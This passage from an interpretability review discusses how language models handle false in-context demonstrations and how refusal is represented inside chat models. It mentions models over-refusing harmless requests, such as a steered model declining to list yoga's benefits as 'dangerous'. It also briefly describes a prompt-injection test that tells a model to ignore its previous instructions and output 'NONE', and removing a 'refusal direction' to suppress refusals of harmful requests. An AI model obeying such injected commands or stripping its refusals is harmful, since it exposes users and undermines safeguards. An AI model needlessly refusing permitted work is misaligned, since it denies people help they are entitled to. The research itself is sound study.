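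Some effects of the late layers are unrelated to false demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues were surprised to find overthinking after correct demonstrations too, and report that stopping at the critical layer improves accuracy on a majority of datasets. Stopping GPT-J at the slightly later cut improves accuracy on five of 14. On Financial-Phrasebank, which covers the sentiment of financial news, accuracy rises from 75.4% to 83.8%. If the late layers generally lower accuracy, early stopping can appear to correct for false labels when it would have helped without them. The accuracy gap is a better measure than accuracy alone because it subtracts any loss that both kinds of prompt share.

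### Tasks and label words that show the effect

GPT-J's gain, 10.3 points on average, varies widely between tasks. Removing the late layers raises accuracy after permuted demonstrations by an average of 17.5 points on the three sentiment and three topic datasets, but by 4.9 on the other eight. On SICK, where the task is to identify the relation between two sentences, accuracy does not improve (26.1% before and 25.3% after). Difficulty may explain part of this difference, because GPT-J does poorly on several of the eight even with correct demonstrations, which leaves fewer correct answers for the late layers to override.

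The label words may matter as well. Sentiment and topic labels describe the text directly, while several of the weaker tasks use "True" and "False", whose meaning depends on the question. Halawi and colleagues ran SST-2 in 15 prompt formats, which allows a comparison of labels on the same texts. In ten formats, accuracy rises and then declines after wrong demonstrations, and all ten use "good" and "bad" or "positive" and "negative" as labels. The four that lack this pattern use "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or numbers of stars. The remaining format, with "liked" and "hated", works badly even with correct demonstrations. The task is the same in every format, so difficulty in judging the reviews can't easily explain the difference.

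In the toy version of SST-2, which uses "A" and "B" as labels, accuracy after wrong demonstrations still declines in the late layers, but it never exceeds chance in the early layers. Halawi and colleagues cite this result as evidence against the idea that the model simply learns new names for the classes. They argue that if it did, swapped natural labels and arbitrary letters should give the same results at every layer, and they don't.

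Their argument shows that the early layers are sensitive to the label words' usual meanings. It is weaker evidence against the *late* layers inferring a different task, because "A" and "B" have no usual meaning for the early layers to detect in either case.

### The three properties of a false induction head

Since removing late heads worked in GPT-J, Halawi and colleagues looked for the particular heads involved. They started with the *induction head*, a known type of attention head that finds an earlier token similar to the current one and copies whatever followed it. A head that did the same with examples and labels would spread false labels. Given the new item "beet", it would find "tomato" and "kale" among the examples and copy the label that followed them, "sport".

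Such a head needs three properties. It must be *label-attending*, which means that from the last token of the prompt it attends to the labels of the examples. It must be *class-sensitive*, which means that it prefers the labels of examples from the same class as the new item. And it must be *label-promoting*, which means that it raises the probability of the labels it attends to. Halawi and colleagues measure the two attention properties with a single number, the *prefix-matching score* of a head $h$:

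$$PM^{h} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Att}^{h}(x, y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{same class}] \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Att}^{h}(x, y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{other class}].$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}^{h}(x, y_i)$ is the attention from head $h$ to the label $y_i$ of example $i$ when the head processes the new item $x$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the example belongs to the stated group and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the number of labels. "Class" means the example's true class, regardless of its label.

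An invented prompt has six examples and three labels, and "beet" is the item to classify. One head distributes its attention over the labels as follows.

| Example | True class | Label in the prompt | Attention to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomato | vegetable | sport | 0.25 |
| kale | vegetable | sport | 0.20 |
| hockey | sport | animal | 0.06 |
| tennis | sport | animal | 0.04 |
| horse | animal | vegetable | 0.05 |
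| cat | animal | vegetable | 0.05 |

The remaining 0.35 of the head's attention goes to other tokens. Attention to same-class labels is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, and attention to other-class labels is 0.20. With three labels, the second sum is halved, so the score is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. A head that attended equally to all six labels, at 0.10 each, would score 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. The fraction in front of the second sum ensures that such heads score 0 when the classes are equally common. A head that ignored the labels would also score 0, and a head would reach the maximum of 1 only if it attended solely to same-class labels.

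The formula doesn't depend on whether the label is true. If the same head attended in the same way in a prompt with correct labels, it would copy "vegetable" and help the model answer correctly. "False induction head" therefore describes what a copying head does in a misleading prompt, and it need not be a special kind of head that only spreads errors.

Halawi and colleagues computed the score for every head, averaged over incorrect prompts from the Unnatural dataset. In GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the scores stay low in the early layers and rise around the critical layers. The match in depth is suggestive, but many other things also change halfway through a network. Removing GPT-NeoX's late heads hardly changes its gap, even though its scores rise in the same way, so the match alone doesn't show that the heads cause the gap.

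### Removing five heads

To get causal evidence, Halawi and colleagues set the output of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J to zero, about 1% of the model's 448 heads. They chose the heads using only the toy dataset, then tested the effect on all 14 real datasets. Removing the heads reduced the accuracy gap by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy after correct demonstrations by 1.3 points. As a control, removing five random heads narrowed the gap by only about 4%.

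The effect is again clearest on SST-2, a set of film reviews. Removing the five heads closes 54.6% of the 53.1-point gap between accuracy after correct demonstrations and accuracy after permuted ones, leaving about 24 points. Accuracy after correct demonstrations also rises by 5.9 points, to 92.6%, so accuracy after permuted ones must rise from 33.6% to about 68.5%. Removing *every* head above layer 16 raises it only to 58.6%. The five heads were selected on toy examples about vegetables and sports, and their effect on film reviews is the strongest part of the evidence because it rules out the possibility that they matter only for the toy examples.

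The average of 38.9% slightly overstates the effect because it weights each dataset's percentage reduction equally, however small the gap being reduced. RTE, a sentence-pair dataset, has the largest reduction, 95%, but its gap is only 6.2 points. Without RTE, the average is about 35%.

Small gaps distort the results for the other kinds of prompt much more. The five heads reduce the gap by an average of 15.1% with half-permuted labels and 31.5% with random labels. Random heads appear to widen it by 16.5% and 18.7%, but nearly all of that comes from RTE, where their figures are −218% and −292%. This suggests that the starting gaps on RTE were very small. Without RTE, the averages are close to zero for the random heads in both settings, and about 14% and 23% for the five chosen heads. The effect remains, but it is noticeably weaker when the false labels don't follow one consistent rule.

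The control also has a weakness. Halawi and colleagues describe the comparison heads only as random, and heads drawn from the whole network would often come from early layers. Showing that these five heads matter more than other *late* heads would require comparing them with random sets from the same layers. On the Unnatural dataset, the improvement grows as the number of high-scoring heads removed rises from five to 15, 35 and 75.

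The small loss after correct demonstrations is surprising if these are ordinary copying heads, because copying true labels should help. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that such copying does help in the newer models Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores reduced the models' ability to learn from examples far more than removing the same share of random heads. A further experiment blocked only the attention to tokens that follow similar earlier tokens, to test whether the copying pattern itself caused this reduction.

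The two findings can both be right. A model that has learned what "positive" means hardly needs 40 examples to classify a film review, so removing some copying heads may do little harm. With arbitrary labels, which *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* also used, the examples are the only source of the answer. Removing induction heads would then repair the output after false demonstrations but weaken an ability the model needs for other tasks. GPT-J's results may show this loss. Its accuracy after correct demonstrations falls by 5.7 points on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, and by 5.9 points on TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type.

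### Checking that the heads promote the false label

A head can attend to a word and lower its score, as Ortu and colleagues found for false facts in a prompt. High attention to a label therefore doesn't show whether a head promotes that label. To measure this, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output separately, which shows how it would raise or lower the score of every word. Their *false label promoting score* is the increase for the permuted label minus the increase for the correct one.

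The five heads have an average score of 6.5 on the Unnatural dataset. Across 100 sets of five random heads, the average is −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the chosen heads score about 16 standard deviations above the random average. This shows that they push towards the false label. It also confirms the third property independently of the first two, because the researchers chose the heads by where they attend, not what they write.

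How strongly the heads promote the false label is less certain, because the method normalises each head's output before decoding it, which rescales small and large outputs to the same overall size. The score is therefore good evidence of the direction of a head's contribution, but a score of 6.5 does not mean that the head adds 6.5 to the false label's final score. The removal experiment is the better guide to the size of the effect.

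None of these measurements tests whether the heads use the early layers' answer as input or only outweigh it in the model's output.

### Results on hate speech

Of the 14 datasets, Ethos and TweetEval-Hate come closest to the recognition of harm that matters in the refusal case. In both, the model decides whether a text is hateful. The texts are online comments in Ethos and tweets in TweetEval-Hate. These are also among the datasets that the account of an overturned early answer fits worst.

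After correct demonstrations, GPT-J scores 71.1% on Ethos and 64.8% on TweetEval-Hate, where guessing would give 50%. Permuted demonstrations lower its scores to 30.9% and 39.4%, which are below chance, so it is following the false labels. Removing the late layers changes these scores.

| Dataset | Model | Correct labels | Permuted labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethos | Full GPT-J | 71.1 | 30.9 | 40.2 |
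| | Without late layers | 64.3 | 38.0 | 26.4 |
| TweetEval-Hate | Full GPT-J | 64.8 | 39.4 | 25.4 |
| | Without late layers | 62.2 | 45.8 | 16.4 |

The gap shrinks by about a third in both cases, less than in the general result. Half of that reduction on Ethos, and nearly a third of it on TweetEval-Hate, comes from the model getting worse after correct demonstrations. After permuted demonstrations, the reading at layer 16 is still right less than 50% of the time on both datasets, compared with 63% on film reviews. The logit lens therefore doesn't show a correct answer at layer 16 for the late layers to overturn, whatever GPT-J has worked out about hatefulness by then. An earlier layer might do better, since layer 16 is past the critical layer.

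GPT2-XL provides little evidence here because it scores only 52.7% and 53.0% on the two datasets after correct demonstrations. This is close to guessing, so it has little ability for false labels to suppress. GPT-NeoX reaches about 60% on both datasets. On Ethos, removing its late layers raises accuracy after permuted demonstrations by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error of about 3 points.

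On Ethos, when every label follows the permutation, removing the five heads narrows the gap by between a fifth and a third, compared with 6% for random heads. With half-permuted labels, however, removing the five heads widens the gap by 5.2%, while removing random heads narrows it by 7.3%. With random labels, removing the five heads widens it by 1.2% and removing random heads widens it by 2.4%. On TweetEval-Hate, removing either set of heads widens the gap by 36.2% with half-permuted labels. With random labels, removing the five heads widens it by 27.1%, compared with 15.3% for random heads.

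These percentages show that the repair is unreliable on the tasks most similar to harm recognition. When the examples no longer follow a single consistent rule, the heads that spread false labels about vegetables and films stop explaining GPT-J's errors about hateful text. The percentages are noisy because they refer to smaller gaps than those in the fully permuted setting, so they don't show that the heads protect the model against false labels on hate speech.

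The comparison with refusal is still limited, because a model that classifies a comment as hateful answers in the vocabulary of the question, and GPT-J had no refusal training. The weak results here don't rule out that a chat model trained on refusals represents harm more clearly.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Removing the five heads leaves about 61% of the gap on average. Halawi and colleagues say they may have missed other components that contribute to the errors, or zeroing the heads may have done damage, so they suggest using average values instead of zeros. Such damage would normally lower accuracy, so it is more likely to have hidden part of the heads' effect than to have created the improvement.

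They also concede that their setting is narrow. All the main experiments involve text classification with many wrong examples, which few users would write. But they argue that real errors are often just as systematic. For example, a beginner who writes the wrong method name throughout a program gives a code-completing model a prompt with consistently permuted names.

In a preliminary experiment, Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-NeoX eight of the classification tasks with an inserted command to ignore the previous instructions and output "NONE". Stopping after layer 20 gave better accuracy than running the entire model, and in some cases better accuracy than the model achieves without any examples. A hostile command has little in common with a false label except that both are in the prompt and compete with the right answer, so the result suggests that late layers give weight to misleading context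 more generally. The experiment covered only one model, and Halawi and colleagues did not look for the heads responsible.

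## Checking whether the early answer was a judgment at all

After false demonstrations, GPT-J's early layers favour the right label more often than its output does, and removing five late attention heads closes part of the gap. The early reading could be a judgment that later layers take as input, a default that they adjust to fit the prompt, or an unfinished prediction. Separating these possibilities requires changing the early state and checking whether the output changes to match. Halawi and colleagues did not do this. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) did in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, but their prompts use irrelevant labels instead of false ones.

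### Working out the answer, then putting it into words

Models can often classify texts correctly when the examples use labels that have nothing to do with the task, such as "cat" and "dog" for whether one sentence implies another. Tao and colleagues proposed that models do this in two steps. An *inference function* works out the answer, and a later *verbalization function* translates it into the labels the examples use. If that is right, an answer taken from one prompt should also work in another prompt with different labels.

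They tested this by interchanging activations between two runs. In the donor run, the examples use the labels "true" and "false", the first sentence of the new pair implies the second, and the model answers "true". In the recipient run, the examples use "cat" for implication and "dog" for no implication. The first sentence of its new pair does not imply the second, so the model answers "dog". The researchers replaced the recipient's residual stream at the last token with the donor's, one layer at a time. The results for Gemma-7B, a base model from Google, fall into three ranges.

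| Layer of the replacement | Typical output | Likely state of the donor's stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | "dog", the recipient's own answer | No usable answer yet |
| 18–20 | "cat", the donor's answer in the recipient's labels | An answer that is not yet tied to a word |
| 21–27 | Increasingly "true", the donor's own word | A word already chosen |

The important output is "cat", because neither run produces it on its own. At layers 18 to 20, the replacement produced the equivalent of "cat" at least 70% of the time in nearly all settings.

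The same pattern appeared in three other base models, at depths that hardly depended on the label words. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the range of layers where the replacement worked began at layer 15 in Mistral-7B, 24 in Gemma-2-27B and 34 in Llama-3.1-70B for every label set tested. The pattern also appeared with film reviews and news topics. Similarly, a probe trained on Gemma-7B's states under "true" and "false" could still decode the answer under other label words at layers 15 to 20, but its accuracy fell to chance in the last eight layers.

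Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the donor's stream might contain only a description of the sentence pair, from which the recipient solves the task again. To check, they gave the donor a different task, such as deciding whether the sentences came from government files or from fiction, while the recipient's examples were still about implication. The recipient could then produce the donor's answer more often than chance only if that answer was already in the stream. It did so in all settings but one, and the rate began to rise at the same layer as before. The rates varied a good deal between tasks, and Tao and colleagues treat this experiment as weaker support. Both runs also used "true" and "false" here, so the experiment shows that some answer exists by the middle layers, but only the "cat" result shows that the answer isn't yet a word.

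This is much better evidence of a reporting stage than a flip under the logit lens, because the late layers visibly use what the middle layers supply. It also suggests that a false induction head could do the verbalizing, turning an inserted "implied" into "cat" by copying the label of same-class examples, although Tao and colleagues did not look for individual heads. With vegetables and sports, such a head could find similar examples by surface resemblance, without any judgment. Surface resemblance helps less with implication, where two pairs in the same class may share no vocabulary or subject. The model could still be using shortcuts such as counting shared words, and Tao and colleagues don't claim to know how it reaches its answer.

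### Swapped labels as a false report or a new code

If the late layers can translate "implied" into "cat", they could also translate "positive" into "Negative". GPT-J would then judge a film review correctly and output the correct label under the mapping in the permuted examples. This is the different-task explanation, under which permuted labels produce no override.

The two-step account predicts Halawi and colleagues' result with "A" and "B" as labels, where early accuracy never rises above chance. If the middle layers hold the answer in a form close to its ordinary wording, the logit lens would rank "Positive" above "Negative" for a good review, whatever labels the examples use. It would favor neither "A" nor "B", because the answer has no connection with either letter until the late layers translate it. Tao and colleagues saw signs of such a form on AGNews, a dataset of news topics. When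 a middle-layer replacement failed to produce the intended label, the model often gave words like "science" or "politics", which are close in meaning to the ordinary labels "sci/tech" and "world". With letter labels, it is also strange to call a model wrong for following swapped examples, because neither letter means "positive" and both ways of assigning the letters are equally good.

The "A" and "B" result doesn't count against the new-code reading, but other results do to some extent. GPT-J uses the supposed code poorly. On film reviews it gives the swapped label 66.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% accuracy under the ordinary labels. Some of that shortfall may come from the model's age and size. On another set of film reviews, Gemma-7B's accuracy fell from 84.4% with natural labels to 70.9% with "cat" and "dog", while Llama-3.1-70B's barely changed (91.3% and 90.8%). Tao and colleagues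 also cite earlier research in which smaller models tended to ignore flipped labels and larger ones used them. Because the tendency to use flipped labels grows with model size, it looks more like a skill than a failure.

The results with random labels are harder to explain under the new-code reading. With random labels the model has no code to learn, yet removing the five heads still narrows GPT-J's accuracy gap somewhat, so copying does some harm even when no rule could justify it. But the gap is smaller than with permuted labels and less of it is due to the heads, which suggests that a fair part of the original effect probably depends on the consistent rule.

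Tao and colleagues' method could test this directly with a label set that reverses the ordinary labels, though none of theirs does. The donor would be a good review in a prompt with correct labels, and the recipient a bad review in a prompt with swapped labels. If the model follows its examples, both runs answer "Positive". If inserting the donor's middle-layer state then makes the recipient answer "Negative", the late layers have taken a correct judgment as input and reversed it. That would establish that the model has a reporting stage when its demonstrations are false. Whether to call the reversal a false report would still depend on whether the examples had set up a rule.

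### Adding one to a correct sum

Arithmetic gives a clearer example of a late stage that changes an ordinary answer. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where 7 fits the pattern. All six could follow the pattern to some degree and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight examples.

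To find out how, Ye and colleagues compared each prompt with its ordinary version ("1+1=2") in Gemma-2 9B. They used *path patching*, a form of activation interchange that lets a replaced activation act only along a chosen route through the network. They propose the following sequence:

1. At the "=" in each example, the early layers draft the ordinary sum.
2. At the answer that follows, a group of heads looks back at the "=" and registers that the answer given differs from the draft.
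3. At the final "=", six *function induction heads* in layers 25 to 39 attend to the earlier answers and write the shift of +1 into the stream.
4. Heads in the last two layers help settle the final scores.

Unlike ordinary induction heads, which carry over a token, these heads carry over a rule. Each contributes a part. For example, one raises the score of the next number up, and another raises the scores of all larger digits.

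With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B gave the shifted answer on 86% of prompts. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six heads with those from the ordinary prompt, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. Setting the six heads' outputs to zero or to their averages had the same effect as replacing them, so the result doesn't depend on using zero, which is an unnatural value for them. The logit lens scores under the two kinds of prompt start to diverge clearly only after layer 25, which also fits the proposed order.

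A successful repair can't by itself distinguish a serial design from parallel routes. But a +1 rule needs a sum to act on, and models couldn't copy the right answer in the main behavioural evaluation because it never appeared among the examples. The late computation therefore has to use the drafted sum or work it out again. Using the draft is the simpler explanation, but these replacements change only the rule, not the sum. Swapping the drafted sum and checking whether the output becomes the new sum plus one would test this explanation directly.

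The 18 heads in the proposed circuit recover most, but not all, of the effect of the shifted examples (78.4%). Together, the heads in the last two layers push the output back towards the ordinary sum, so some competition remains even after the rule has arrived. Gemma-2 9B also did better when the answer appeared among the examples, which suggests that it copies the answer when it can.

Ye and colleagues describe false demonstrations as the same kind of two-step task as off-by-one addition. In both, the model computes an ordinary answer $y = g(x)$ and then applies a change learned from the examples, $z = f(y)$. For off-by-one addition, $g$ is the sum and $f$ adds one. For permuted labels, $g$ sorts a news story into its topic and $f$ swaps that topic for another. The analogy is good, but their experiments don't include permuted text classification, so it remains an interpretation of Halawi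 and colleagues' results.

If this account is right, removing the late heads is a questionable fix. A model that answers 7 has followed its instructions, and the intervention that changes its answer to 6 has stopped it from learning the task. Replacing the outputs of the same six heads also substantially lowered accuracy on adding two instead of one, on multiple-choice answers shifted by a letter, and on a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet.

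The six heads also contribute, crudely, to addition in base 8, where 13+35 is 50 rather than the ordinary 48. On 100 sums where both digits of the ordinary answer needed adjusting, Gemma-2 9B adjusted both in 16. On 100 where only the last digit needed adjusting, it made the right change in 14. Without the six heads, it made no adjustments. But on 100 sums that needed no adjustment, the full model got seven wrong, and replacing the heads' outputs prevented those errors. The heads can help or harm, depending on whether the rule they take from the examples applies to the new item, and anyone who switches them off has to know in advance whether it does.

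### One bad example among several good ones

Permuted prompts contain a consistent rule, so a model has some reason to follow them. It has much less reason to follow a single wrong example among several right ones. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studied this situation in four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, using two tasks. In one, the model has to work out a hidden arithmetic operator from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and apply it to a new calculation. In the other, it has to learn made-up words for colours and objects.

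Corrupting one of the four to eight examples lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by 58 in the worst case. The errors were systematic. When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in the operator task, the wrong answer matched the corrupted operator 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice between the two wrong operators.

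Jiao and colleagues then trained probes to detect whether a given operator occurred in the examples. The probes could detect both the correct and the corrupted operator from the early-to-middle layers. Under the logit lens, both operators had negligible probability until late in the network, then rose together. In the paper's main illustration, the final logit-lens probabilities are 39% for the correct operator and 22% for the corrupted one, compared with 53% and 0% when all the examples are correct.

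Parallel competition describes these results better than a right answer that the late layers overturn. The probes show that the model accurately represents both rules in the prompt, but they don't show that it has decided which one is right. Under the lens, the correct operator has a higher probability on average wherever either operator has a meaningful probability, so these averages show no flip.

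The effects of removing attention heads support the same conclusion. Jiao and colleagues identified *vulnerability heads*, mostly in early-to-middle layers, which attend heavily to particular examples and react strongly when those examples are corrupted, and *susceptible heads*, mostly in late layers, whose support for the correct operator drops most under corruption. If the early stage had settled on the right rule and only the late stage went wrong, removing early heads should not help. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing eight vulnerability heads improved accuracy under corruption by a relative 11.1%, while removing eight susceptible heads improved it by 4.3%. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the late heads helped more. In Qwen3-4B, removing either kind improved accuracy by no more than 2%, so the heads explain little of the damage there.

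Two features of the design limit how far this counts against Halawi and colleagues. First, Jiao and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that the models do poorly on without examples, scoring near chance on the operator task and below 10% on the invented words. The models therefore have no prior answer for a late stage to override, whereas GPT-J has learned something about film reviews before it reads any examples. Second, the lens and probe prompts asked the model to name the operator, while the accuracy figures come from prompts that let it reason step by step and then calculate, so the internal readings don't measure the computation that produced the errors. The study does show that late confidence, and late heads whose removal helps, can occur where there was no early judgment.

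### Late layers that repair an answer

Late layers can also turn a wrong early answer into a right one. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, an independent researcher's study of 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, looked for this on 278 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ only in something that reverses the answer, such as a negation. They contain no false demonstrations. For each layer $\ell$, Deng computed

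$$\mathrm{DiD}(\ell) = \big[\mathrm{logit}_\ell(t_{+}) - \mathrm{logit}_\ell(t_{-})\big]_a - \big[\mathrm{logit}_\ell(t_{+}) - \mathrm{logit}_\ell(t_{-})\big]_b,$$

where $t_{+}$ and $t_{-}$ are the two candidate answers and $a$ and $b$ the two prompts. Subtracting one prompt from the other removes any general preference for one of the words. If the sign in the middle layers is the opposite of the sign at the output, the model has leaned towards the wrong answer on the way, which Deng calls a *wrong-dip*.

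The models distinguished at least 97% of the pairs correctly at the output, yet many showed such a dip. To check whether the lens had created the dip, Deng moved middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and found that they made the model favour the wrong word there too. But for Llama-3-8B, the dip was 0.72 with the logit lens and only 0.023 with the transplant. A lens can therefore greatly exaggerate a disagreement between the middle layers and the output, and the main evidence for an overturned answer in GPT-J comes from the logit lens. The tuned-lens replication by Belrose and colleagues offers some reassurance, but it used other models.

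Deng also silenced the last 15% of the layers. On 200 pairs about who did what to whom, this changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer for 29.3% of items in the third with the largest dips and 3.4% in the third with the smallest. The late layers were therefore correcting some of these answers, but not most. On the negation pairs, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%.

Rescue and overthinking conflict less than they seem to, because each study's setup favors one kind of reversal. Deng's models almost always end with the right answer, so a middle layer that disagrees with the final output is almost always wrong. Permuted demonstrations produce many wrong outputs, so in that setting the middle layer is often right when the two disagree. Both patterns would appear if early predictions were just rough and only loosely tied to the final one. Gradual assembly of the answer can therefore explain some of GPT-J's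 early accuracy, but it less easily explains why removing five late heads restores so much accuracy on film reviews.

The findings may also fit together because the middle layers hold the answer that would usually follow and the late layers adapt it to what the prompt requires. This adaptation would make the answer right when the sentence contains "not" or an extra one is added to the sums, but wrong by the usual standard when the labels are permuted. This is a conjecture, since the studies differ in their models, tasks and measurements, but it explains more of the results than the idea that late layers introduce errors.

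What the middle and late layers each do also depends on training. Deng fine-tuned two models until they gave reversed preferences every time. Qwen2.5-7B kept its old preference in the middle layers and reversed it late, while in Llama-3-8B the middle layers changed. Two models can therefore behave identically even if only one has a late reversal. These are single-author results, mostly from single training runs, but they are a reason not to assume that a chat model trained in 2026 handles false labels the way GPT-J does.

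### How far false demonstrations meet the four conditions

There is reasonably good evidence that language models can form judgments internally. In the four models Tao and colleagues studied, a middle-layer state encodes the answer before the model chooses a word, and later computation uses that state. The evidence is weaker for GPT-J with permuted labels, where the logit lens shows only a modest early-layer advantage, and none on the hate-speech datasets.

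Whether the judgment persists into the late layers is unproven, because Tao and colleagues concentrated on settings where the models classify well. Their probe falls to chance in the last layers, but that doesn't show that the judgment disappears. A probe trained on one set of label words may fail only because the format has changed. A clearer test would be to train a probe on correct prompts in several label sets, then apply it to the late layers of permuted prompts that the model gets wrong.

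The experiments offer evidence that the report can change without the judgment, but none of them changes the judgment while holding the report fixed. Replacing six heads in Gemma-2 9B changes the report from 7 to 6, and the 6 suggests that the ordinary sum survived the intervention. Removing false induction heads from GPT-J may likewise change the reported label without changing the judgment, but nobody in these studies read the judgment again afterwards.

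In Tao and colleagues' prompts, the model's report follows the inserted answer, which is good evidence that the model ordinarily uses the early answer. The evidence is only indirect for the heads that Halawi and colleagues found, because those heads may pick out examples of the same class by surface resemblance rather than by the model's judgment.

It is therefore plausible that the models first form a judgment and then report it, and the evidence for this is now stronger than the original experiments alone could provide. Most of the added evidence comes from newer models that were answering correctly. The same evidence weakens the case for an override, because a late stage that translates answers into the prompt's labeling scheme will label a good review "Negative" whenever the examples consistently do so. An override in the strict sense is most likely when the labels are random, and in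 that case the known heads account for only about a quarter of GPT-J's loss.

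## Separating recognised harm from the decision to refuse

With false labels, the correct answer and the reported answer are words from the same short list, so a difference between them is easy to see. Harm and refusal are harder to tell apart inside a chat model because it has been trained to refuse harmful requests, so almost any internal state that correlates with harm also correlates with refusal.

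### One direction that controls refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the best-known attempt to find refusal inside chat models, did not separate recognised harm from the decision to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between the average residual stream over 128 harmful requests and the average over 128 harmless ones, at every layer and every template token after the request. They then kept the direction that best controlled refusal on separate prompts.

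They tested the direction by removing it and by adding it. To remove it, they subtracted every state's component along the unit vector $\hat{r}$, at all layers and tokens:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x.$$

The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but far fewer after the direction was removed. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

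That reply is ambiguous, as steered refusals usually are. The model may have registered yoga as dangerous, or it may have begun to refuse and then supplied a stock reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they named the "refusal direction" for its effect and that it could instead represent "harm" or "danger". Their data can't distinguish these possibilities because they filtered out harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer and harmless ones that it was inclined to refuse, which left harm and refusal almost perfectly correlated.

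Later work has also questioned whether there is only one such direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues in which families of directions could mediate refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that removing the single direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but did not eliminate them. It also found that harmless requests the model wrongly refused overlapped with the requests it answered, although a general refusal signal should have separated them. Either the direction partly tracks harm, or wrongful refusals arise in some other way.

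### Reading the request one step earlier

Zhao and colleagues addressed the ambiguity by reading the model's states at both the end-of-instruction token and the end-of-prompt token. They used the chat models Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Qwen 2 (7 billion). They first looked at what happens when the template tokens between the request and the answer are missing. The table gives refusal rates on AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests.

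| Model | With template tokens after the request | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen 2 | 98.0% | 81.3% |

All three models still refuse most of the requests without the template tokens, so much of the refusal is already available at the end of the request. The figures therefore support a weaker claim than Zhao and colleagues' inference that models may not form a refusal signal until they process those tokens. Part of the drop in refusals could also come from the unfamiliar format, since chat models rarely receive prompts without the closing tokens.

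To find out what each token encodes, they compared new requests with two reference groups, harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it accepts. At layer $l$, the average states of these groups are $\mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}$ and $\mu^l_{\text{accepted harmless}}$. A new request with state $h^l$ gets the clustering score

$$s^l(h^l) = \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

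The cosine measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). A state with a cosine of 0.80 to the first average and 0.74 to the second scores 0.06, so it is closer to the refused harmful requests. The cut-off of zero is a convention, and Zhao and colleagues note that the best value may differ.

Testing whether a token groups prompts by harm or by refusal requires looking at the model's mistakes, because the model normally refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. If a token encodes harm, a harmful request that the model accepts should score above zero and a harmless request that it refuses should score below. If the token encodes refusal, the signs should be reversed. On average, scores at the end-of-instruction token matched the harm pattern in all three models, and scores at the end-of-prompt token matched the refusal pattern.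 Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the request grouped both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

Part of the reversal could reflect which collection a request came from, because the accepted harmful requests seem to differ between the two tokens. An appendix describes collecting them separately. For the earlier token, a request could count as accepted if the model answers it when the template tokens are missing, which happens often enough in AdvBench. For the later token, the researchers needed a third collection, Sorry-Bench, because the models refuse nearly everything in the other two. The refused requests that define the reference group come from those other two collections.

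### Two scores for each request

Averaging the clustering score over all $L$ layers gives a single number at each token:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^l\big(h^l_{t_\text{inst}}\big), \qquad \Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s^l\big(h^l_{t_\text{post-inst}}\big).$$

Each score uses reference averages from its own token. Zhao and colleagues call these scores the model's beliefs about harmfulness and refusal. "Harmfulness score" and "refusal score" are safer names, since each only measures how close a state is to two averages.

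On Llama 2, the two scores rise and fall together when the model correctly refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, but not when it makes mistakes. Harmless requests that it refused have negative harmfulness scores, and many of the harmful requests that it accepted have positive ones. These cases are the overrides that the judgment-then-report account predicts, at least on this measure and in this model.

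### Two directions from nearly the same prompts

Subtracting one average from the other at each token gives the two directions:

$$v^l_{\text{harmful}} = \mu^{l,\,t_\text{inst}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{l,\,t_\text{inst}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v^l_{\text{refuse}} = \mu^{l,\,t_\text{post-inst}}_{\text{refuse}} - \mu^{l,\,t_\text{post-inst}}_{\text{accept}}.$$

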